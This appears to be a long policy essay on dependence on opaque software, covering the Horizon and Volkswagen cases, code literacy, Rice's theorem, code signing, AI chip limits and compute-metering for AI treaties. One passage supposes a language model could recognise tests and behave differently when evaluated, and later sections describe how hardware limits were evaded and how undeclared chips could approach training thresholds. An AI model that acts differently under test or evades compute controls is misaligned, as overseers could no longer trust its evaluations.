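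The faults emerged slowly, and mostly through people outside the Post Office. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the first report in 2009. In 2012 the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, and the firm's interim report in 2013 recorded two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015, the same year a former Fujitsu engineer told the BBC that staff could change branch accounts remotely. Then 555 former subpostmasters sued the Post Office in a High Court case that Computer Weekly dates to 2018. Their computer expert examined Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Parliament quashed most of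 the convictions by statute in May 2024.

The affair supports the fourth step of the argument well. The errors continued for over a decade, and the Post Office, which was the alleged victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, had great power over people who could not see inside the system to check its figures. It is less certain how much the legal presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose the evidence, and has pointed out that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court.

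Horizon is a problem for the second step, however. Britain did not license programmers or ban debuggers, and any subpostmaster was free to learn to code. That freedom did little to protect them, because it did not give them access to the program and its records, which belonged to someone else. They needed a court to order disclosure and an independent expert who could understand what was disclosed. A licensing scheme could have made such experts scarcer.

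### Changing the rule on computer evidence

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) and stopped accepting responses that April. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in law enforcement, replied that software developers and the prosecution should bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable.

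In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Under the text in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, believed that she would make the change through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it, and UK Parliament records show that the bill has since become law. Unless Parliament returns to the subject, the change depends on court rules and guidance to prosecutors.

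The main official objection has been that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden of proof could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron answered that evidence so widespread should not be above the law (also reproduced by Parallel Parliament). Arbuthnot replied more practically that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output, and criminal justice continues to function in both countries.

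A new burden of proof would not by itself give the defendant access to the system. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked the minister how the victim of a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system". This is almost word for word the third step of the dependence argument, and the problem arose in a country where anyone is allowed to program.

Some cases are still open. Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the first appeal involving Capture, a faulty accounting program that branches used before Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and its reviews of those cases were behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

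### Volkswagen

In the Volkswagen emissions case, outsiders found the fault without seeing any code. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test and turned them down on the road.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable measuring equipment and drove them around California. The results, published in May 2014, showed that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when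 they were tested on rollers in a state laboratory.

Regulators asked Volkswagen to explain the gap. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator tested them again and found their emissions were still far too high. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

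Road tests had already exposed the cheating by the time researchers read the code to learn how it worked and how far it had spread. In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues examined about 900 copies of engine software and found a possible cheating routine in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They also described the exact conditions the software used to detect a test, and found a second family of such routines in Fiat Chrysler cars.

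So outside testing can sometimes replace access to code, which weakens the third step. It worked here because anyone with the right equipment could measure the exhaust and compare it with a legal limit. Horizon was harder to test from outside. A subpostmaster could see a shortfall on the screen, but the main record of what the branch should have held was Horizon itself, and its faults were intermittent, so nobody could reproduce them on demand.

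Volkswagen also exploited a weakness in testing. The official test followed a fixed, published pattern, so the company's engineers could write software to recognise it, and they avoided being caught for about six years. Contag and colleagues made the same point about black-box testing in general, which examines only inputs and outputs. Varied tests in ordinary conditions are much harder to recognise, but the university's measurements still had no effect until regulators with the power to keep cars off the market acted on them.

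### Would licensed auditors be enough?

Most people already depend on software they can't read, just as they depend on medicines they can't analyse. Hardly any driver could have read Volkswagen's engine code, and few subpostmasters could have read Horizon's. A licensing rule would not take away an ability most people never had, so the third step is too strong as it stands. But people who can't read code benefit when someone else can read it for them, provided the supplier doesn't choose that person.

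A serious objection to this whole argument is that if a few experts do the checking anyway, a government could license them, let them inspect everything, and restrict programming for everyone else. Thimbleby (2025), an expert on computer evidence, argues in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* that both digital technology and its developers need regulating. Such regulation need not restrict who may program at all. Countries license surgeons without stopping anyone else from studying anatomy. They could likewise require qualifications for work on software that courts or hospitals depend on, while leaving everyone free to write and examine programs.

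The two cases give some reason to doubt that official auditors would be enough by themselves. The Post Office appointed expert investigators but was free to dismiss them. American regulators had approved the Volkswagen cars before a university team with no official role noticed the problem. Official powers still mattered, because they allowed the High Court to obtain the error log and the regulators to obtain the confession. Auditors could probably be enough if they had full access, did not depend on the audited company for their contracts, and could publish what they found. They would also need to act on complaints from people with no technical knowledge, because the subpostmasters knew something was wrong years before any expert confirmed it.

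A licensing scheme could include all of that, but it would still lose the people who investigate without permission, such as the West Virginia engineers. Such people matter most when the official auditors have missed something or the licensing body has reasons not to look. The scheme would also put pressure on the auditors, who could lose their licences if they offended the licensing body.

### AI models

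Stallman and Doctorow worried about programs that somebody understood but others were not allowed to examine. A large AI model's weights, by contrast, are unreadable even to its developer, so publishing them doesn't make the model understandable.

Someone who holds a model's weights can still run as many tests as they like without the developer watching, retrain the model to correct a fault, and keep using the same version after the developer has withdrawn it. People who reach a model only through a company's website can test it too, but the company can limit their tests and may change the model between tests. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would therefore slightly reduce outsiders' ability to read a model, and reduce their ability to repair or replace one much more. The methods that the plan would require companies to publish would help rival firms, but not users without a data centre.

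Under the MIRI draft's ban on training research, fewer outsiders would learn how such models are made. But with frontier training halted and today's open-weight models still available, researchers might have decades to study models that no longer changed every few months. The systems people depend on could then become less opaque.

Since nobody can read a model's weights, outside testing matters even more for AI than it did for cars. The Volkswagen trick may also be harder to rule out. A car's software had to infer from speed and steering that it was being tested, while a language model reads the test itself and may recognise it. Researchers could eventually examine Volkswagen's code and find the routine responsible, but with a model they may find no single routine, even if they have all the weights.

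## Would teaching more people to program reduce that dependence?

Few subpostmasters could have read Horizon's code, and some writers on education and the media see that kind of helplessness as a gap in schooling. They want schools to teach programming to everyone, as they teach reading, so that ordinary people can understand the software they depend on. *Code literacy* is the ability to read, write and reason about programs, at any level of skill. Rules that reserve programming tools for licensed users would hinder a campaign to spread it, because people learn to program mostly by programming.

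### The case for code literacy

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked for four decades on the idea that computers could support a new literacy. He writes in *Five Powerful Ideas about Technology and Education* that literacies usually start as the skill of a small profession, such as scribes, and that at first many people read what only a few can write. By that comparison, computing is still at this early stage, since nearly everyone uses programs but few people write them.

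His main example is a year-long physics class for sixth-graders, who are about 11. Reviewers of the grant proposal thought it outrageous to teach vectors, quantities with both a size and a direction, to children that young. In the class, a vector was an arrow on the screen that pupils could drag with a mouse, and a one-line program made an object move at the speed and in the direction the arrow showed. The pupils learned vectors easily and used them to control video games they wrote themselves. This is diSessa's account of his own class, and it concerns learning physics, not supervising software. The class's programming environment, Boxer, which his group built, is more relevant to opaque systems. Most of its tools were boxes that pupils could open to see how they worked, and then change. Commercial software seldom allows that, even for users who program well.

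In *Understanding Computer Programming as a Literacy*, the writing scholar Annette Vee describes how the English crown began to govern through documents after the Norman Conquest, starting with the Domesday Book survey. By the late thirteenth century, land law favoured written contracts over witnesses' memories, so even people who could not write had to sign or seal documents. Most people learned to read only centuries later, and in the meantime power shifted towards those who could. Vee thinks something similar is happening with code. Databases now hold people's employment, health and citizenship records, and those who can't program increasingly rely on those who can. She doesn't claim that learning to code would free anyone by itself. The historian Harvey Graff found that literacy alone did not lift people out of poverty or a low social class, though being unable to read could hold them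 back.

The comparison also implies that the remedy would be slow. Algebra took roughly 300 years to become something most people learn, according to diSessa's *Computational Literacy* (2022). The share of American high-school students taking it fell from about 60% in the first decade of the twentieth century to about 25% in 1955, then rose to 80% or more in 2013. A change that slow would come too late for anyone worried about what AI will do in the next ten years.

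The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff is more openly political. *Program Or Be Programmed* (Rushkoff, 2024), the latest edition of his 2010 book, adds a section on AI. In a magazine essay, *Code Literacy* (2012), he argues that people who can't code have to accept software with whatever limits and agendas its makers gave it, and can't tell whether a limit comes from the technology or from what the company wants. He gives the example of children who think Facebook exists to help them make friends, when its programmers are working out how to make money from data about them. The example is odd, because that code runs on Facebook's own computers, where no user can read it, and a child can learn how the company makes money without writing any code. Rushkoff also asks for less than his book's title suggests. In an interview, *The User's Dilemma* (2021), he says he isn't asking everyone in the present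 generation to be a programmer, and compares such a demand to asking illiterate adults to learn to read when they could listen to the radio.

These writers promise several benefits, and the evidence for one may not support another. People who understood code could check whether a system works as its owner claims. They could change the settings of software that acts against their interests, or replace it. They could also take part in decisions about technology as voters, jurors or officials.

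Checking a system takes the most skill and also requires access to it. Self-defence depends heavily on who controls the device, since even a good programmer may be unable to replace the software on a locked phone. Taking part in decisions requires only a sound general idea of what software can do and how it fails.

### What programming lessons achieve

Supporters of programming lessons often add that the lessons teach children to think. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) tested this by combining 105 studies with 9,139 participants in total, mostly schoolchildren, whose courses lasted 25 hours on average. On skills outside programming, such as mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking, those who had learned to program scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than comparison groups, enough to move an average pupil from the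 50th percentile to about the 68th.

Most of the gain disappears in a fairer comparison. Pupils who learned to program outscored pupils who had received no special teaching by 0.64 standard deviations, but they outscored those who had received some other kind of instruction by only 0.15, enough to move an average pupil to the 56th percentile. Much of the apparent benefit therefore probably comes from extra teaching of any sort. Studies published in journals also reported bigger gains than those that were not.

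diSessa would not have expected much more. In the 2022 talk, diSessa recalled that the psychologist Edward Thorndike found in the 1920s that no school subject improves the mind in general much more than another. He thinks people become smart by reading Shakespeare or a mathematics book, and that merely learning to read does not do it. If he is right, the same goes for code.

For people who depend on opaque software, it matters more whether programming lessons teach programming. They do, but the evidence is limited. Only 13 of the studies that Scherer and colleagues collected measured programming skill, with an average gain of 0.75 standard deviations. Studies that assigned pupils at random found a gain of 0.29, and the others found 0.95. Most of the research in the whole collection dates from the 1980s and 1990s. The outcomes were also test scores, and a pupil who does better on a programming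 test after 25 hours of lessons is still far from able to find an intermittent fault in a national accounting system.

More recent results come from the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS), which tested eighth-graders, aged about 14, in 2023. Twenty-four countries chose to include a test of *computational thinking*, the ability to recognise which real problems a computer could solve and work out the steps. Pupils arranged ready-made blocks of code in exercises on topics such as an automated bus or a farm drone. *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy* (Fraillon, 2024) reports that, on average, 10% of pupils fell below the lowest of four levels and another 24% reached only the lowest, which covers short sequences of commands and simple loops. Only 6% reached the highest level, where pupils understand how a complex problem breaks down into smaller ones and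 can produce mostly precise and efficient solutions.

Average scores vary widely between countries. Taiwan averaged 548 points against an international average of 483, and 52% of its pupils reached the top two levels, compared with 29% internationally (Taipei Times, 2024). The United States averaged 461, down from 498 in 2018 (*U.S. Eighth-Graders’ Scores Decline on International Assessment*, NCES, 2024). Scores vary even more within countries. In most countries, over 270 points separated the top tenth of pupils from the bottom tenth, and children from better-off families usually did better.

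Governments have spent money and lesson time on the subject. diSessa credits the computational-thinking movement with $100 million of American science funding and, arguably, with prompting the national computing curriculum in the UK. The ICILS scores show little sign of a general improvement, since five of the seven countries with comparable results had no significant change between 2018 and 2023. This is only weak evidence against compulsory lessons, because the pandemic closed schools between the two rounds and countries differ in much besides their curriculum. The results also exclude UK pupils, because the UK did not take part in 2023.

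Programming may not be the right subject to teach for self-defence. The main ICILS test measured how well pupils find, judge and present information with a computer, and about half scored too low to show that they could make basic judgements about the credibility of digital information. In *Why Johnny Can't Program*, Rushkoff admits that the young "digital natives" he had once celebrated for seeing through the media proved less able to judge their sources and the intentions behind the programs they use. Spotting a scam message or changing a privacy setting requires no programming, and most American pupils told ICILS they had learned to do both outside school. An hour spent on those skills would probably protect a teenager better than an hour of programming.

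### When AI writes the program

In 1961 the engineer Peter Elias predicted that students would soon talk to computers in language so natural that there would be little left to teach about programming. Vee, writing before coding agents existed, noted that this had not happened. Coding agents have since made the prediction largely true of writing programs. But people still need to learn to read programs, and many can now make software they cannot explain.

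A shopkeeper who has an AI agent build an accounting tool escapes one part of the subpostmasters' problem, because the shopkeeper can keep the code and show it to any expert or to a different AI. But the shopkeeper can't tell from the code whether the tool adds up the takings correctly, and may not think to ask someone who can. Anyone who needs the agent for every later change also now depends on an AI company instead of a software supplier, and the company's model is opaque too.

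Using AI can also get in the way of learning to read code. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who had used the programming language Python for more than a year but never Trio, an add-on for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete, correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

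The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper and Anthropic's summary both give 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The research came from Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

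Most of the AI users did try to understand what they were doing, even though the instructions were to work as fast as possible. Among the 25 whose screen recordings survived, 21 asked the assistant for at least one explanation, and only four asked for code and nothing else. Shen and Tamkin sorted nearly all of them into six groups by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
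|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

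The people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their work scored worst, so having AI check their work did not teach them to understand it themselves. These groups were tiny, though, and people chose how to work, so those who asked only about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

The experiment has other limits. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so it shows little about complete beginners. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how long the gap lasts. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users have less need to think about what to ask, but they did not test an agent, or whether people check software before relying on it. They cite research in which consultants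 without technical training could do data-science work with AI but could no longer do it without the AI.

Keeping AI out of lessons would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%, so the researchers switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. A school that wanted pupils to learn to code without AI would face the same problem with homework.

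A better-designed assistant might do less harm, or even help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system that teaches through simulated situations. In a study of people preparing for a bar examination, its users gained 0.56 standard deviations more than users of an ordinary assistant on a test of immediate learning. The plausible range was wide, from 0.10 to 1.05, and the system had no clear advantage over a language model set up to act as a teacher. The study covered law rather than programming, but it suggests that an assistant's effect on learning depends heavily on whether it is designed to teach or to complete the task.

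### Attackers, neural networks and experts

Someone who can find a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it, so wider teaching might produce more attackers as well as more defenders. Rushkoff appeals to both uses, citing generals who feared that America would lose its technological lead on "the cyber battlefield". School lessons are unlikely to add much to the danger, because 25 hours of programming does not teach anyone to break into a bank's computers, and people determined to do so can already study from free material. Advanced security training deserves more caution, as do the strongest coding agents, which let people who never studied programming do skilled work. Locked devices also put defenders at a disadvantage, because an owner who finds a flaw can report it but may not be able to fix it, while an attacker can exploit it without anyone's approval.

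A more basic problem is that being able to read code doesn't help anyone understand a trained neural network, because nobody can read its weights. This removes much of the benefit that Rushkoff had in mind. Programming still helps in two ways. An auditor can read the ordinary code around the model, which determines what information the model receives, what it can do without a person's approval and what records are kept. A programmer can also test the model from outside. For example, a reporter could write a short script that submits the same job application a thousand times under different names and counts the rejections. The reporter would also need to know some statistics, and the company would have to allow the test or be unable to stop it.

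Perhaps, then, a country only needs enough independent experts and doesn't have to teach everyone to program. The subpostmasters' High Court case, for example, relied on one computer expert. In a country with 700,000 pupils in each school year, the 6% who reach the top ICILS level would amount to 42,000 people a year, and training a small fraction of them as experts would provide plenty of auditors. This objection is largely right for checking systems, and spending money on access and auditors' independence would probably do more than spending it on compulsory coding.

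Teaching every child a little programming would still give more of them the chance to find out that they are good at it. If only those who choose programming learn it, the experts will come mostly from the families whose children already do best. Vee worries that a small and fairly uniform group already makes the important decisions about software.

People without technical skills also have to decide which experts to believe. Judges and juries in the Horizon cases heard from people who vouched for the system, and could have doubted them without reading its code. It would have helped to know that large programs nearly always contain faults, that some faults come and go, and that staff with the right permissions may be able to change the records. This modest literacy is closer to what medieval landowners needed to know about contracts than to what scribes knew about writing.

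Vee makes the same case for lawmakers, but she supports it with examples rather than measurements. One is the Stop Online Piracy Act, an American bill that stalled in 2012. She argues that officials' misunderstandings of programming obscured such debates and nearly produced crippling or unenforceable laws. Better advisers might have prevented that without any change in schools, but voters have no technical advisers. To judge a proposal to restrict computers, they would need to know, for instance, that nobody can build a machine that runs every program except the dangerous ones, and that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. A teacher could probably explain both in a few lessons without teaching any programming.

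## Can computers be kept from running dangerous programs while staying general-purpose?

The claim that nobody can build a machine that runs every program except the dangerous ones rests partly on a theorem published in 1953 by the American logician Henry Gordon Rice. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

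### What a checker cannot decide

Suppose a company sells a checker called Guard. Given the text of any program, Guard should answer "harmful" if running the program would erase the owner's disk, and "safe" if it would not. A programmer then writes a program called Contrary, which contains a copy of Guard and works in two steps:

1. Contrary runs Guard on Contrary's own text.
2. If the answer is "harmful", Contrary stops without doing anything. If the answer is "safe", Contrary erases the disk.

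Guard is wrong whichever answer it gives, and if it never gives one, it has also failed. Improving Guard does not help, because the programmer can put the new version inside a new Contrary. The same argument applies to checking whether a program will send spam or copy a password file. Turing's 1936 paper contains one such proof, that no machine can decide for every machine whether it will ever print a 0.

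Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about nearly all the programs people actually use, which is why antivirus software is worth having. A checker can also reject any program it cannot prove safe. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users load into its core. It accepts them only if it can prove in advance that they will finish and stay within permitted memory, so it also rejects some harmless programs.

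An operating system can often prevent harm without predicting what a program will do, by withholding what the program would need to cause it. For example, a torch app cannot record conversations if the phone denies it access to the microphone. This works when the harm requires something the operating system controls, such as files, cameras or the network. It is much less useful when the calculation itself is dangerous, because training an AI model takes only data, memory and a great deal of arithmetic.

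AI models add a further difficulty because the same fairly short program can run a harmless language model or a dangerous one. The models differ in their unreadable weights, which the program loads as data. "Harmful" is also an imprecise property, since the free factoring program described earlier does the same arithmetic whether its input is a public challenge number or somebody's encryption key.

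### Code signing

A locked device avoids judging programs altogether, because it runs only those on an approved list. The cryptographic marks it checks come from a process called *code signing*:

1. The approver, for example a company that makes games consoles, creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every console.
2. A developer submits a program, and the approver decides whether to accept it.
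3. The approver's computer calculates a fingerprint of the program, a number of fixed length that depends on the whole file. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint.
4. The approver uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, which goes out with the program.
5. Before running the program, the console calculates the fingerprint again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If it doesn't, the program will not start.

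A toy version of RSA shows why outsiders can't forge a signature. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the program's fingerprint is 8. The console accepts any signature whose cube leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 33. The approver knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can use those two primes to work out the private key, 7. Raising 8 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, which is the signature. The console calculates 2³ = 8 and starts the program. Anyone could find this signature by trial and error because 33 is so small, but for a number of 2,000 binary digits, nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without finding the two primes.

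An owner might replace the program that checks signatures, so manufacturers build a chain of checks. Permanent code in the chip checks the start-up program, the start-up program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the apps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025) that most modern phones and some laptops have hardware of this kind. He proposes using similar features in AI chips because they bind hardware to software, so that a chip's owner can no longer run whatever they like on it.

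Rice's theorem doesn't prevent code signing from working, because the device checks a program's signature without predicting what the program will do. The signature shows only that someone approved the program, so it doesn't guarantee that the program is safe. A careless or pressured approver can sign a harmful program, and every device that accepts the signature will run it.

An approved list also fails to keep out unapproved code if it includes programs that run other programs. A web browser runs code from the pages it opens, and a spreadsheet can run macros that its user wrote. Either one gives the owner a general-purpose computer again, though a slower one. A strict approver therefore has to limit such programs or leave them out. Apple, for instance, forbids most iPhone apps from downloading code that changes their features.

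Lists of forbidden programs restrict users less than lists of permitted ones, but they are much easier to evade. If the list identifies programs by their fingerprints, changing one character of a program gets it past. If the list describes behaviour, Rice's theorem guarantees that some programs will be misjudged, and people who want to evade the list will look for them. Lists of permitted programs work to the extent that the device stops being general-purpose for its owner.

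Some participants in online debates about AI treaties have suggested that high-performance chips should run only signed code. That might be a tolerable nuisance in a data centre with a few large customers, but if the rule extended to laptops, every laptop would become a locked device.

### Matrix arithmetic and gaming chips

If production of consumer hardware grows too fast, Plan A's fallback is to redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. People could still run whatever other software they like. Such a redesign would be difficult because AI uses the same arithmetic as many other programs.

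A *matrix* is a grid of numbers. To multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, a computer takes each row of the grid, multiplies each entry by the matching number in the list, and adds up the results. To turn a character in a game, a graphics card usually multiplies each point on the character's surface by a four-by-four grid, which takes 16 multiplications per point. Programs that simulate weather or the flow of heat solve equations with enormous grids. A neural network multiplies its inputs by grids of weights, which is the same kind of calculation as in the game but with far more multiplications. In a language model that is 8,192 numbers wide, a single square grid takes 67 million multiplications for every word or piece of a word.

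Nvidia's published specifications for the H100 and for the RTX 5090, its best gaming card of 2025, show where AI chips and gaming chips differ:

| | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |
| Memory speed | 3,350 gigabytes per second | 1,790 gigabytes per second |
| Fastest link to other chips | 900 gigabytes per second | About 128 gigabytes per second |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 990 trillion operations per second | 210 trillion operations per second |
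| 64-bit arithmetic | 34 trillion operations per second | 1.6 trillion operations per second |

Memory limits the size of the model a chip can hold, and memory speed limits how quickly the weights reach the circuits that multiply them. Links between chips matter most in training, because chips working on one model have to keep combining their results. The last two rows concern number formats. AI works well with coarse numbers of 16 or even 8 binary digits, but many scientific simulations need 64.

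The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied whether China could use gaming cards to get round American export rules. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and five times as fast in 2035. The best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, though, and provide three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. Their drivers, their shape and Nvidia's licence terms make them awkward to use in a data centre, but IAPS thinks engineers could make them work there with substantial effort. Chinese workshops have reportedly been rebuilding gaming cards with better memory.

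The row for 64-bit arithmetic shows one way to make a chip bad at something. Nvidia's gaming chips have very few 64-bit circuits because games hardly need them. Software can only imitate the missing circuits by combining many lower-precision operations.

A manufacturer could leave out AI circuits in the same way, but consumers would notice. Games now use small neural networks to sharpen the picture and generate extra frames, and phones use them to process photographs and speech. Removing fast links would affect consumers less, and Nvidia already dropped its dedicated connector from its top gaming card in 2022.

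Limiting memory would also hamper training more than ordinary use. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters would need about 1,150 gigabytes, the memory of 36 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Running the finished model takes an eighth of that, or less if its owner compresses the weights. But people who edit video or work with large 3D scenes also want a lot of memory.

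Manufacturers can make chips that are good at games and much worse at training large models, and to some extent already sell them, but they cannot make a good gaming chip that is incapable of AI. Any numerical limit separating gaming chips from AI chips would also give manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just short of it. IAPS knew of no technical definition precise enough to avoid this problem. It advised American officials to keep asking, for now, whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres.

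### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried making chips that recognise an unwanted calculation and slow it down. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of gaming cards to earn ether, the Ethereum network's currency, by "mining", which meant repeating one kind of calculation an enormous number of times. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed without slowing games. The company said the chip, its firmware and the driver software checked one another so that nobody could simply remove the limit. In May it announced the same kind of limit for new versions of several other cards.

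The limit on the first card failed within about a month. Later versions lasted longer, but miners regained part of the lost speed in 2021, and by May 2022 mining software could run at full speed on the limited cards. That September Ethereum stopped using mining, and Nvidia soon removed the limit.

Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target for Nvidia's limiter because the calculation was public, hardly changed, and used memory in a distinctive way. Even so, the limiter did not slow the mining of some other currencies. AI training is much harder to recognise because it involves many calculations that researchers keep changing and that overlap with those used in graphics and science. A detector strict enough to catch new training methods would probably slow down legitimate programs too.

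Other limits of this kind might last longer. Nvidia wanted to keep gamers happy and was selling its cards anyway, so it had less reason to persist than a government that feared a catastrophe. Even a 15-month delay can be worthwhile. But people keep graphics cards for years, and once someone publishes a way around a limit, it stops working on every card of that type at about the same time. Nvidia's practice of building cards with few 64-bit circuits has not failed suddenly in this way.

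### Counting operations

A limit on the total amount of computation avoids both problems. A meter can count multiplications without anyone knowing what they are for, so the owner may run any program until the allowance runs out. The machine stays general-purpose except for very large jobs.

Whether anyone can build the meter is an engineering question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or limiting AI hardware by how close they are to use. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

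| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, locating chips by signal delay |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Meters on chips, proof of how someone trained a model, hardware off-switches |
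| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training that needs cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on connections built into chips |

One proposed meter would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would have an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop an essential part of the chip when the allowance reached zero, unless a new licence had arrived. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. The H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for debugging and offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify them. Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

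The H100 also has a limited form of code signing, in which each chip uses keys installed at the factory to check that its firmware has an approved signature. This does not restrict which programs a customer may run, and the designers did not intend it to withstand physical attacks by the chip's owner. Ansari therefore thinks a treaty should aim for chips on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. A state laboratory might be able to alter a few chips by hand, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive.

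Software can already recognise AI training in a data centre from its use of power, memory and network connections. In one set of tests, it was 95% accurate across ten types of model. At that rate, it would make 500 mistakes in every 10,000 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work.

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The mature ones mostly apply to buildings, companies and shipments, so they suit data centres but would do little to control home computers. To limit large-scale training today, a government would have to rely more on inspectors and records than on the chips themselves.

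### What sixteen chips could train

MIRI's draft treaty would let a group of 16 H100s go undeclared, require approval for training above 10²² FLOP and ban nearly all training above 10²⁴. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that:

- 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
- 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days
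- 10²⁴ takes 100 times as long, or about five years

The shorter times given earlier, 7.3 days and two years, assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and a slightly more efficient job. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of an undeclared group of chips could secretly pass the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the level at which the ban applies. With current training methods, the chip limit does roughly what its drafters want.

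However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better training methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The following table applies both rates to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and includes a single RTX 5090, also running at 40% of its rated speed.

| Years of progress | 16 H100s, 3 times a year | 16 H100s, 60 times a year | One gaming card, 3 times a year | One gaming card, 60 times a year |
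|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 380 years | 380 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 30 days | 126 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 200 days | 12 hours | 42 years | 38 days |
| 3 | 67 days | 12 minutes | 14 years | 15 hours |

At the slower rate, the gaming card would still need about six months after six years of progress. The table leaves out memory, which would be a serious obstacle for one card. The faster rate is also hard to believe over several years, since three years of it would mean a 216,000-fold improvement. But even the slower rate would bring the banned model within reach of an undeclared group in two or three years.

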